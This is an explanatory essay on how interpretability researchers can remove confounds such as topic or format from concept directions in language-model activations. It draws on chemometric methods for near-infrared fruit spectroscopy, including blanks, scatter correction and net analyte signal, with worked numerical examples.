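# Removing nuisance variation from concept directions: what interpretability can learn from spectroscopic signal correction

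## Concept directions and spectra as mixtures of signals

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, have found that many recognisable concepts, such as fear, toxic language, or whether the subject of a sentence is plural, each correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. They find a direction by comparing example texts, so it tends to also reflect other differences between the examples, such as topic, length and style.

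Analytical chemists have worked on a problem of the same form since the 1970s. The light a fruit absorbs depends on its sugar, but also on its water, temperature and skin, so anyone who wants to measure only the sugar has to account for the rest. Chemometrics, the branch of chemistry that applies statistics to such measurements, has developed methods for this. The same linear equation describes both problems, so we can restate a chemist's correction in terms of language models and derive where it should fail.

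### Activations, probes and steering

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector with several hundred to several thousand entries, and the next layer adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector is called an *activation*, as is the average of such vectors over a passage. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), a study of what concept measurements respond to besides the concept, averages over the passage, while *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt.

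A *concept direction* is a vector in this space that is taken to represent a concept. *ConceptBasis* (2026) traces the idea to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues described regular offsets between word vectors (the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen"). The simplest method today, the *difference of means*, averages the activations for texts that have the concept and for texts that lack it, then subtracts one average from the other. When the texts come in pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers, researchers average the differences within pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this gives the same vector.

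A *linear probe* detects a concept by taking the dot product of a direction w with a new activation h and adding a constant c. The concept counts as present if the score, w · h + c, passes a threshold. The direction can be a difference of means, or it can come from logistic regression, which adjusts w until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its output. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, write the steered activation as h + αv, where v is the direction scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength.

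### Measuring sugar with light

A *spectrum* is also a list of numbers: how much light a sample absorbs at each of many wavelengths. Near-infrared light, from about 780 to 2,500 nanometres, is useful because different molecules absorb different parts of it, depending on the frequencies at which they vibrate. According to the review *Non-Destructive Detection of Fruit Quality*, chemists first applied near-infrared spectroscopy to water and protein in grain. *Visible-NIR ‘point’ spectroscopy in postharvest fruit and vegetable assessment* reviews three decades of its commercial use on fruit.

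Growers want to know how much of a fruit's content is soluble solids, mostly sugar. The standard method destroys the fruit, because it involves squeezing out some juice and putting a drop on a refractometer, which measures how strongly the juice bends light. *Fibre Refractometry for Minimally Invasive Sugar Content Measurements within Produce* gives the exact definition of soluble solids content as the percentage by weight of dissolved solids in a pure sucrose solution with the same refractive index and temperature as the juice.

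A near-infrared instrument can estimate a fruit's sugar content without damaging the fruit, but only after someone has fitted a rule that converts spectra into sugar values. To fit the rule, they record the spectra of many fruits, then squeeze the same fruits and measure the juice with a refractometer. Chemists call this fitting *calibration*. It is the same operation as training a linear probe, with refractometer readings in place of labels. *Verification of Commercial Near-Infrared Spectroscopy Measurement and Fresh Weight Diversity Modeling*, a study of small tomatoes, describes a desktop instrument that uses a handful of wavelengths. Two of them, 882 and 902 nanometres, relate to sugar. Another, 842 nanometres, is used to correct for the length of the light's path through the fruit, and one in the water band probably helps to compensate for temperature.

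The substance a chemist wants to measure is the *analyte*, and anything else that changes the spectrum is an *interferent*. In fruit, the biggest interferent is water. *NIR Spectroscopy for Predicting Physicochemical and Functional Quality Attributes of Berry Fruits* reports that absorbance in berries is highest between about 1,370 and 1,460 nanometres, mainly because of water, with smaller overlapping contributions from other compounds that contain hydroxyl groups. These compounds include sugars, so when sugar is the analyte, water partly hides its signal. The review *Postharvest Fruit Grading Technologies and Equipment* lists cultivar, origin, season, temperature, peel and measurement position as other factors that disrupt calibration. It cites a portable device for apples that explained 76% of the variation in soluble solids in independent laboratory validation, with a typical error of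 0.67 percentage points, but still needed recalibration with field data.

### The mixture model

Both problems fit one equation:

h = m + y a + z b + noise

Here h is the activation or the spectrum, and m is a constant offset that all samples share. The number y is the amount of the concept (or analyte), and z is the amount of something else. The vectors a and b are the *encoding directions*. The vector a is the change in h when y rises by one unit and everything else stays fixed, and b is the same for z. For fruit, y might be the percentage of sugar and z the temperature, so a is the change in absorption at each wavelength when sugar rises by one percentage point. For a language model, y might be whether the character in a story is afraid and z whether the story takes place at sea. Real data contain many nuisances, each with its own b, but most of the problems they cause already occur with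 one.

The offset m matters because the average activation in a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is far from zero, as the forum post *Understanding counterbalanced subtractions* stresses. Subtracting one average from another cancels m, which is part of why differences work better than raw averages.

The equation expresses the measurement in terms of its causes. Chemists call this a classical model, and they call a model that predicts concentration from a spectrum an inverse model. *Chemometrics United*, in The Analytical Scientist, says that classical models are easier to interpret and warns that inverse models can mislead. A probe is an inverse model because it estimates y from h. The vector whose dot product with h gives the best estimate of y is the *detecting direction*, and it need not point along a. The trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025) also cautions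 that the vectors inside a fitted calibration can mix contributions from the analyte and the interferent.

In fruit, a and b are not at right angles because absorption bands overlap, so a change in z also changes the component along a. There is a common theoretical reason to expect overlap in language models too. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and that many directions cannot all be perpendicular. According to the forum post *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs*, each active feature therefore produces a small interference along the others. The overlap can be larger. In restaurant reviews, Klein measured cosines from 0.65 to 0.83 between the direction for opinions of the service and the direction for opinions of the food (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

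### When a nuisance becomes a confound

A *nuisance* is a property that changes h but is not the one we want to measure. It is also a *confound* if it correlates with the concept in the data used to find the direction.

Suppose half of the frightening stories and half of the calm ones take place at sea. The sea then adds the same amount to both averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other, apart from some scatter that shrinks as the number of stories grows. Now suppose most of the frightening stories take place at sea and few of the calm ones do. The difference between the averages then includes a contribution from the sea, and collecting more stories in the same way reduces the scatter but does not remove that contribution.

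Two dimensions are enough to see by how much. Let b = (1, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. Let y and z each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, with a correlation of 0.5, so that they agree in three texts out of four. Leaving out the noise, there are four kinds of text:

| y | z | Share of texts | h − m | Score along (1.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
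| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 12.5% | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | 12.5% | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 37.5% | (−1.6, −0.8) | −2.4 |

Among texts with y = +1, the average of z is +0.5, so their average activation is m + a + 0.5b. For y = −1, it is m − a − 0.5b. Since y differs by 2 between the groups, we estimate the concept direction as half the difference of their means, which is a + 0.5b = (1.1, 0.8). If the correlation were r instead of 0.5, the estimate would be a + rb. The estimate leans towards the nuisance, at an angle of 36 degrees to b, compared with 53 degrees for the true encoding direction.

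As a probe, (1.1, 0.8) gives the score 1.3y + 1.1z, so flipping the nuisance moves the score 85% as far as flipping the concept does. The sign of the score is still right in every row of the table, so the probe would be 100% accurate on clean data. Klein makes the general argument that a score equal to the concept plus a smaller multiple of the nuisance ranks every positive example above every negative one, just as the pure concept would. Errors appear only when there is noise, and they appear first in the two middle rows, where concept and nuisance disagree and the margin is 0.2.

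Karlekar and colleagues showed how bad this can get when they looked for the direction of grammatical number in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In their training data, 95% of singular subjects stood in simple phrases ("The grandfather") and 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause. A difference of means from the model's tenth layer identified number correctly in 93% of cases when the test data had the same correlation, 50% when the correlation was gone, and 6% when it was reversed. A detector that responded only to the relative clause would get 95%, 50% and 5%. In the equation, this is the case where b is much longer than a. Logistic regression did little better, at 93%, 57% and 19%.

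Whether a nuisance is a confound depends more on the dataset than on how the nuisance usually relates to the concept. Klein trained probes for negative sentiment on Amazon reviews, with either negation words or the first person as the nuisance. Negation is naturally associated with negative sentiment, appearing in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person appears in 66% and 68%. Klein resampled the training reviews so that the nuisance matched the sentiment 90% of the time, then edited test reviews to add or remove only the nuisance. The edit typically moved the sentiment score by 12 to 17% of the gap between the classes for the first person, and by 5 to 6% for negation. Part of this difference comes from the edits, since replacing "not good" with "bad" can sharpen an opinion. Measured as an increase over probes trained on uncorrelated data, the effects are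 11 to 16% for the first person and 9 to 11% for negation. By both measures, the probes picked up the first person at least as readily as negation.

Confounds also weaken steering, because adding the direction to the model adds the confound along with the concept. Xenos and colleagues built steering directions for ten concepts by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for one, and skewed the examples so that about 90% came from a single topic. The cosine between these directions and the topic direction reached 0.85, and the steering score (a combination of concept, fluency and attention to the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2) fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Removing the topic component brought the score back to 0.58, which is good evidence that the confound caused the loss. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026)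 also reports confounds in its emotion directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A nuisance can get into a score through correlated training data or through overlap between a and b, which has an effect even when the data are perfectly balanced. With r = 0 in the two-dimensional example, half the difference of means is a, but a · b = 0.6, so the probe's score is y + 0.6z. Klein tested both effects on artificial activations generated from the mixture model. With a and b at right angles, sensitivity to the nuisance rose from about zero with uncorrelated training data to about 0.75 when concept and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Agreement of 90% is a correlation of 0.8, so the formula a + rb predicts a sensitivity of 0.8 before noise. With uncorrelated data, sensitivity rose as the angle between a and b shrank, while the accuracy of the ordinary probes hardly changed.

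### Where the analogy is weaker

A chemist knows much about a and b before taking any data. Molecular physics determines the wavelengths at which each bond absorbs, so a dip at the wrong wavelength suggests an error. There is no comparable theory of where a language model should encode a concept such as fear.

Chemists also have the refractometer, which measures y by a different physical principle and in a definite unit. The nearest equivalent for a concept is a label from a person or another model, which is less reliable. Klein used restaurant reviews that crowd workers had labelled for opinion of food and service. One worker agreed with the majority of four others about 90% of the time on whether an edit had changed either opinion. Concepts also have no unit comparable to a percentage point of sugar. If every y is doubled and a is halved, the product y a stays the same, so the data don't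 determine the length of a. The direction is unaffected, but steering strength has no natural scale. Sofroniew and colleagues set steering strengths relative to the average length of the activations at that layer, and Xenos and colleagues scale by the length of each token's activation. Both conventions are reasonable, but neither provides a unit for the concept itself.

A spectrum is the final result of a measurement, while an activation is an intermediate result that later nonlinear layers transform. This difference hardly matters for a probe at a single layer, but it matters for steering, because the equation describes only what a vector adds to h and not how later layers change the result. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that activations are robust to small perturbations to a degree that depends on the perturbation's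 direction, so two added vectors of equal length can have quite different effects. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in most of the major open-source models they examined.

A concept may also not have a single *a*. Karlekar and colleagues argue that a direction can fail in a new context because the model encodes the concept differently there, even without a confound. In that case *a* depends on *z*, and removing *b* will not fix the problem. Chemists face a similar difficulty, since temperature changes a fruit's spectrum nonlinearly, but they can warm the fruit and measure how its spectrum changes.

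### What the two fields have already exchanged

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the chemists' correction methods, under the names chemists use, on a language model's activations. Spectroscopy's *From Latent Variables to Large Language Models* (2026) is a glossary that matches terms from artificial intelligence with terms from chemometrics, such as transfer learning with moving a calibration from one instrument to another. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, came closer by running one significance test on both near-infrared data (two datasets) and word embeddings. However, the embeddings were static, with a fixed vector for each word, and the test does not correct anything.

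Partial least squares, the standard calibration method in chemistry, has also been applied to language models. It finds the direction whose scores have the largest covariance with the reference values. When the reference is a yes-or-no label, the first such direction is the difference of means, because summing the activations weighted by their centred labels gives a constant multiple of the difference between the two class averages. Klein confirmed this match numerically and used versions with more components as probes. Earlier, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) used partial least squares to find where a model encodes the order of the entities in a text. Neither used the method to remove nuisance variation.

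Some interpretability papers may already use spectroscopic corrections without their spectroscopic names. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) splits activations into a part that carries meaning and a part that carries nuisance variation, with no reference to spectroscopy. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the direction for one psychological factor and removes its components along the directions for the others, including a placebo direction for days of the week. In spectroscopy, the same formula gives the net analyte signal, which is the part of the analyte's spectrum at right angles to the spectra of all the interferents.

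## Subtracting a reference, and balancing the data

The simplest correction in either field is a subtraction, and a difference of means is already one. With ȳ and z̄ for the average amounts of concept and nuisance in each set of texts, the mixture model gives

difference = (ȳ₁ − ȳ₂) a + (z̄₁ − z̄₂) b

plus noise. The offset m is gone, but the nuisance cancels only if both sets contain the same average amount of it, so a lot depends on the second set, the *reference*.

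### What to subtract from a concept

*Mean-centring* uses general text as the reference. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations of fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, then listed the tokens with the largest dot product with each average. All three lists were the same, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtracting the average for general text, they got "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sport. They also steered GPT-J-6B with vectors meant to trigger simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, mean-centring raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, though it did not help at every layer.

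Their derivation assumes that everything in the target texts other than the concept averages out to zero. Sports stories break that assumption because they are all stories. In *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, ojorgensen (2023) subtracted the general average from the sports average and got tokens such as "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding". With stories of several genres as the reference, the top tokens were "applause", "clinch" and "cheering", with "Wembley" a little further down. The evidence is anecdotal, as ojorgensen says, but it fits the equation, because the second reference contains as much storytelling as the sports stories and the storytelling term therefore cancels.

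*Grand-mean centring* subtracts the average over all the concepts in a study. Xenos and colleagues average the activations for each concept, then average those averages. Including the target concept in the grand mean changes only the length of the resulting vector, because with K concepts, the target's displacement from the grand mean is (K − 1)/K times its displacement from the average of the others. Directions found this way steered better than ordinary differences of means in all three models they tested. A plausible reason is that the peculiarities of many reference sets partly average out, whereas those of a single set all become part of the direction.

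The third option is to use a contrasting prompt or text as the reference, for example by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love". This *counterbalanced* subtraction also removes m, but ojorgensen points out that the result mixes two changes, more love and less hate, unless the model represents them as exact opposites. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, therefore define a direction by its pair of concepts, so fear minus calm is a different direction from fear minus courage, and neither represents fear alone.

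Scherbakov and colleagues built such contrasts for 1,036 pairs of concepts. For each pair, a language model wrote a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each concept. A nuisance that the setup fixes, such as the place, has the same average in both sets of stories, so it cancels in the subtraction. They also put each story into five prompt formats, some of which named the language, the genre and both concepts. The directions hardly changed between formats, with average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97.

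### Blanks and baselines

In chemistry, the nearest thing to a matched text is a *blank*, a sample that contains everything except the analyte:

x_corrected = x_sample − x_blank

If the blank has the same interferents in the same amounts, the mixture model gives (m + y a + z b) − (m + z b) = y a, which is only the analyte's signal. "Hate" is not such a blank for "Love", because it brings in a signal of its own. Blanks are easy to make for a solution of glucose in water, but nobody can take the sugar out of an apple without changing the rest. An ordinary absorbance measurement also involves a subtraction, with the incoming light as a simpler reference. *Preprocessing NIR Spectra for Aquaphotomics* (Roger, Mallet and Marini, 2022) defines absorbance as −log(I/I₀), which equals log I₀ − log I, where I₀ is the light that goes in and I is the light that comes out.

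The word "baseline" has different meanings in the two fields. In interpretability it is a reference condition: *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses it for the average activation over 100 words, which it subtracts from the activation for the word of interest. In spectroscopy it is a slowly varying background on which the peaks sit. Particles scatter some light away from the detector, the instrument counts the loss as absorption, and the amount differs from sample to sample. No fixed reference can remove it, so chemists estimate it from each spectrum separately. *Detrending* fits a low-degree polynomial p in the wavelength λ and subtracts it:

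x_corrected(λ) = x(λ) − p(λ)

*Asymmetric least squares* replaces the polynomial with a smooth curve t that runs beneath the peaks. It chooses t to minimise

Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − tᵢ)² + β Σ (tᵢ − 2tᵢ₊₁ + tᵢ₊₂)²

The first sum keeps the curve near the spectrum, and the second penalises bends, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The weight wᵢ is small where the spectrum is above the curve and large where it is below, so peaks hardly pull the curve upwards. Yan (2025), in *A review on spectral data preprocessing techniques for machine learning*, warns that the method smooths away weak peaks near the baseline. Detrending can also introduce baselines, as it did when Roger and colleagues applied a polynomial to grape spectra that had none.

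These methods don't carry over to a single activation. Neighbouring wavelengths absorb similar amounts of light, so a spectrum can change slowly along its length. The entries of an activation have no such order. Entry 700 is no more closely related to entry 701 than to entry 12, so a polynomial fitted through the entries would be meaningless.

### Balancing the two sets

In the running example, half the difference of means was a + 0.5b = (1.1, 0.8) instead of a = (0.6, 0.8). Mean-centring does not help. The average over all the texts is m and the average over the positive texts is m + a + 0.5b, so subtracting the first from the second gives (1.1, 0.8) again.

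What does help is to change the proportions. If the four kinds of text are equally common, the positive average (leaving out m) is halfway between (1.6, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8), which is (0.6, 0.8). The negative average is (−0.6, −0.8), and half the difference is exactly a. This works however much a and b overlap, since the coefficient of b is zero, and no projection is needed. The nuisance need not be present half the time either. If 80% of the frightening stories and 80% of the calm ones take place at sea, the sea still cancels. (A balanced direction used as a probe still responds to the nuisance through the overlap between a and b, as before.)

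Balancing the data by discarding surplus texts shrinks the dataset. With 1,000 texts in the original proportions, the rarer kinds have 125 texts each, so only 500 texts remain. It is better to weight the texts so that the rare and common kinds have the same total weight. Each of the two averages is then as precise as one over 375 unweighted texts, compared with 250 if we discard. Neither method works if the nuisance and the concept always occur together, because two of the four kinds are then missing and we can estimate only the sum a + b, not a and b separately.

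Chemists who can mix their own samples avoid this by making every combination. *Longitudinal evaluation of glucose detection accuracy by spectroscopic mid-infrared optoacoustic sensing* combined five glucose levels with three of lactate, two of a fat emulsion and two of the protein albumin, so every glucose level appeared with the same 12 mixtures of the other substances. Albumin still had a pronounced effect on the spectra, but that effect could not be mistaken for glucose's. Scherbakov and colleagues used the same kind of design for text, crossing each pair of concepts with five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models. This produced 1,000 stories per concept and cost about 48 cents per pair.

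When nobody has written matched texts, an algorithm can search for matches. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) takes the activation at each token of the positive texts and subtracts the nearest activation from the negative texts, by cosine distance. This should work well when the nuisance has a large effect, because the nearest negative will usually share it. It can fail when the nuisance is small and overlaps with the concept. In the running example, the activation with y = +1 and z = −1 is 2.0 away from the negative with the same nuisance, but only 1.8 away from the negative with the opposite nuisance. The overlap makes the wrong negative closer, and subtracting it gives 2a − 2b instead of 2a. In general, this happens when |b| < 2|a| cos θ, where θ is the angle between a and b. These comparisons use ordinary distance, but cosine distance gives nearly the same ranking when m is long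 and at right angles to both a and b.

Another way to balance a nuisance is to hold it fixed, for example by setting every story on land. This also makes z̄₁ − z̄₂ zero, but it is riskier. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) looked for a truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. On new facts, a direction from affirmative statements alone ranked true affirmative statements above false ones 98% of the time, but it did so for negated statements only 8% of the time. Adding the directions for affirmative and negated statements raised the figure for negated statements to 95%.

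To describe this, the mixture model needs another term, yz d, for the part of the concept's effect that changes sign with the nuisance. The concept direction is then a + d for affirmative statements, a − d for negated ones, and a for a balanced mixture. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated directions. Since this is negative and (a + d) · (a − d) = |a|² − |d|², d must be longer than a, so the larger component of the affirmative direction reverses for negated statements. If a concept direction should work in several contexts, the data should include those contexts in equal proportions on both sides of the contrast.

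### Nuisances that nobody balanced

All this requires the researcher to know what to balance, but a language model can respond to any regularity in a text, including ones the researcher hasn't thought of.

Vicidomini's statements came in pairs that differed in one word and seemed otherwise balanced. In the main dataset that word is the last one, so an activation taken there contains the word's identity as well as any information the model has computed about the statement's truth. Adding a full stop makes the final token the same in both statements. Without the full stop, the vectors that enter the first layer separated true from false statements slightly better than chance (53.4% on average over six models), before the model had computed anything. More seriously, a single direction then did almost as well as a full linear probe, which would have suggested that truth is one-dimensional in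 every model. With the full stop, the probe did clearly better than the single direction.

Other confounds are not visible in the text. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that directions for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering mostly track how much probability the model assigns to each answer. When the labels and the probabilities disagreed, probing and steering reversed. Balancing the data for this confound would require running the model first and then choosing, for instance, equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers to which it assigns low probability.

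Datasets assembled from different sources often cause problems. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that a probe could perfectly separate deductive, inductive and abductive tasks using input format alone. It recommends building benchmarks in which all three share a format, because regressing out the source afterwards may also remove real signal, as in the a + b case. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a simple check for imbalance. A classifier that saw only which words the prompts contained ranked positive test items above negative ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 59.5% for one that saw only length. A high score is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the dataset is flawed, since frightening stories are bound to contain frightening words.

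A direction can replicate well and still contain a confound. Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine above 0.99 between directions from two halves of their stories, but if the story-writing model gives every frightened character short sentences, both halves will have that confound. They also trained on stories from one writing model and tested on stories from the other, and performance hardly dropped. This is better evidence against a confound, but it can't rule out habits that both models share. Xenos and colleagues warn that implicit imbalances can remain after explicit balancing, and they follow centring with contrastive covariance steering, a projection that uses the concept labels.

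### Effects that multiply the signal

Light also takes a longer path through a large grape than through a small one, which multiplies the whole spectrum by a factor k. Subtraction can't correct that. If x = k(m + y a + z b), subtracting m leaves (k − 1)m, which may be larger than the analyte's signal. Chemists therefore estimate k for each sample and divide by it:

| Method | What it estimates | Corrected spectrum |
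|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative scatter correction (MSC) | u and k in x = u + k x_ref + e | (x − u)/k |
| Standard normal variate (SNV) | mean x̄ and standard deviation s of the spectrum's own values | (x − x̄)/s |
| Extended MSC | u, k, f and g in x = u + k x_ref + f s_A + g s_I + e | (x − u − g s_I)/k |

MSC fits each spectrum to a reference x_ref, usually the average of the calibration set, with u as a constant shift and e as the misfit. SNV needs no reference. Its x̄ is the average of a single spectrum over its wavelengths, whereas mean-centring uses an average over samples. Extended MSC adds known spectra to the fit, here one for the analyte (s_A) and one for an interferent (s_I), and often a polynomial baseline. It then subtracts the interferent's contribution and keeps the analyte's. *Correction of Temperature Variation with Independent Water Samples* gives a version that includes only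 the interferent spectrum, for measuring soluble solids in kiwifruit juice.

The analyte itself can affect the estimate of k. Davies and Fearn (2009), in *Something has happened to my data*, made three artificial spectra with one constant peak and a larger one that varied with the analyte, then added shifts and scale factors. After either SNV or MSC, the constant peak varied and the analyte's peak was almost constant. Both methods make the spectra more alike, and matching the largest peak does this best. If the constant peak has height 1 and the analyte's peak is 4 in one sample and 8 in another, scaling the second sample to match the first makes both analyte peaks 4 but reduces the second sample's constant peak to 0.5. Davies and Fearn chose an extreme case deliberately, but they expect some smearing of information across wavelengths in any real dataset.

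Leaving the analyte out of the fit can also distort the baseline. Solheim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *The Use of Constituent Spectra and Weighting in Extended Multiplicative Signal Correction*, simulated two groups of samples that differed in only two protein peaks. A fit with a polynomial baseline and no analyte spectrum absorbed part of that difference and produced a false one at the far end of the spectrum. Including the analyte spectrum removed the false difference, as did giving low weight to the regions where the chemistry varied. Roger and colleagues recommend the second remedy for SNV, estimating the shift and scale from wavelengths that the analyte doesn't affect. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for activations, because nobody knows in advance which entries are free of the concept.

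Normalising the length of an activation can involve the same arithmetic as SNV. *Layer normalisation* is a step inside many language models that rescales an activation before the next part of the network uses it. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) writes it as (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's own entries. This is also the formula for SNV, though many newer models leave out the subtraction. Because of the rescaling, doubling every entry of an activation would not change the input to the next part of the network.

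There is also much less variation to correct in activations than in grape spectra. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured activation lengths at the last token for 5,918 question–answer pairs. In the later layers, their standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in its four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes did almost as well on activations scaled to length 1 as on unscaled ones, and did little better than chance when given only the length. But lengths can be very different at the start of a prompt, so averages over a passage should leave out the first few tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues skip the first 50 tokens of every story.

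Normalising can still remove part of the concept if it comes after mean-centring. Without nuisance variation, the centred activations for a mildly frightening text and a terrifying one might be 0.2a and a. Scaling both to length 1 makes them identical. Before centring, the long offset m dominates the length of both activations, so normalising scales them by nearly the same factor. ojorgensen guesses that models may even have such a large offset because it lets them keep track of a feature's strength despite layer normalisation. Anyone who wants to measure the amount of a concept, and not just its presence, should normalise before subtracting, or not normalise at all.

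## What orthogonal projection keeps and what it loses

Balancing requires control over the texts, and even a balanced direction responds to the nuisance when a and b overlap. *Orthogonal projection* works with unbalanced texts, but it requires us to know b, and it removes whatever part of the concept lies along b. Estimating b from neutral text or repeated measurements is a separate problem, so suppose for now that we know b exactly.

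### The part that only the analyte could have produced

If b has length 1, we remove it from a vector v by subtracting v's component along it:

Pv = v − (v · b) b

With several nuisances, we build a matrix B whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another, and together span all the nuisance directions. The projection is then

P = I − BBᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying v by Bᵀ gives its component along each column, multiplying by B puts those components back together as a vector, and P subtracts that vector from v. Most of the practical work goes into B. *A review of orthogonal projections for calibration* divides it into identifying the harmful information, building a basis for it and choosing how many dimensions to remove.

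The columns must be at right angles because removing overlapping directions one at a time doesn't generally remove them all. For example, if the nuisance directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) and v = (0, 1, 1), removing (1, 0, 0) changes nothing because v has no component along it. Removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) then gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which does have a component along (1, 0, 0). Removing both directions together gives (0, 0, 1). *Pretreatments by means of orthogonal projections* therefore advises chemists to gather all the unwanted information into a single projection.

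In the mixture model, Pb = 0, so

Ph = Pm + y Pa + noise

and z has dropped out. The vector Pa, or a* for short, is the *net analyte signal* for one unit of the analyte. Lorber, Faber and Kowalski (1997), in *Net Analyte Signal Calculation in Multivariate Calibration*, explain why only this part of the spectrum is any use. The rest of the analyte's spectrum is a combination of the interferents' spectra, so some mixture of interferents could have produced it with no analyte present.

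To estimate y, we take the dot product with a* and divide by its squared length:

ŷ = (h − m) · a* / |a*|²

Since a* has no component along the nuisances, its dot product with h is the same as with Ph. We can therefore project the direction once and use it on new activations without projecting them.

Olivieri, Faber and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertainty estimation and figures of merit for multivariate calibration*, give an example with two wavelengths. One unit of the analyte produces the signal (2.5, 4.2) and one unit of the interferent produces (2.8, 1.1). Projecting the interferent's signal out of the analyte's leaves about (−1.1, 2.8). The first entry is negative even though the analyte absorbs at that wavelength. The interferent absorbs more there, so the reading is mostly useful for estimating how much interferent to subtract.

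### How much signal is left

If θ is the angle between a and b, the length of a* is sin θ times the length of a. Chemists call the ratio of these lengths the *selectivity*. In the two-wavelength example it is 3.0/4.9 = 0.61, which Olivieri and colleagues describe as a loss of 39% of the signal. The loss in squared length is 62%, so it matters whether a paper reports length or squared length.

In the running example, with a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (1, 0), the projection leaves a* = (0, 0.8), which has 80% of the length of a and 64% of its squared length. The confounded estimate (1.1, 0.8) also becomes (0, 0.8), as would a + rb for any r. Its score changes from 1.3y + 1.1z to 0.64y, so it no longer depends on the nuisance. But only 0.5 of the 1.1 units removed along b came from the confound, and the other 0.6 belonged to the concept.

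How much this reduces accuracy depends on the noise. If each entry of h has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the dot product with a* has standard deviation σ|a*|. Dividing by |a*|² gives ŷ an error with standard deviation σ/|a*|, which equals σ/(|a| sin θ).

| Angle between a and b | Length left | Squared length left | Error in ŷ, relative to 90° | Readings to average for the same precision |
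|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 87% | 75% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 53° (running example) | 80% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 10° | 17% | 3% | 5.8 | 33 |
| 0° | 0% | 0% | no estimate | none suffices |

Projecting b out of a loses nothing when the two are at right angles, and little when they are 60° apart. At 10°, we would need to average 33 independent readings to get back the precision we had at 90°. If a and b point the same way, nothing remains of a. With estimated vectors, though, the remainder is never exactly zero. Even if it is pure noise, rescaling it to length 1 makes it look like any other direction. Checking the remainder's length before rescaling can catch this.

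Errors in the estimate of b also matter more when the angle between a and b is small. Suppose a and b are equally long and our estimate of b is off by 2° in the plane they span. If a and b are 90° apart, the projected direction responds to the nuisance 3.5% as strongly as to the concept. If they are 10° apart, it responds 17% as strongly when the estimate tilts away from a, and 25% as strongly when it tilts towards a.

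Chemists often work with very little remaining signal. Lorber and colleagues measured protein in ground wheat using near-infrared readings at six wavelengths, which they say chemists consider an easy application. Nobody had measured the interferents' spectra, so they removed the protein's contribution from the calibration data and treated whatever the remaining spectra spanned as interference. The net analyte signal was at most about 2% of each test sample's signal. This is a harsher measure than sin θ, because it divides by the signal of the whole sample and not just the protein's. They estimated that such a small signal amplifies errors more than 40-fold. Even so, after they excluded one outlier, the typical error was 0.29 percentage points of protein, in samples that ranged from 7.9% to 14.4%.

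I would not expect projection to work as well on activations as it does on spectra. A spectrometer's noise is tiny compared with the spectrum, whereas the "noise" in an activation includes everything else the model represents about the text.

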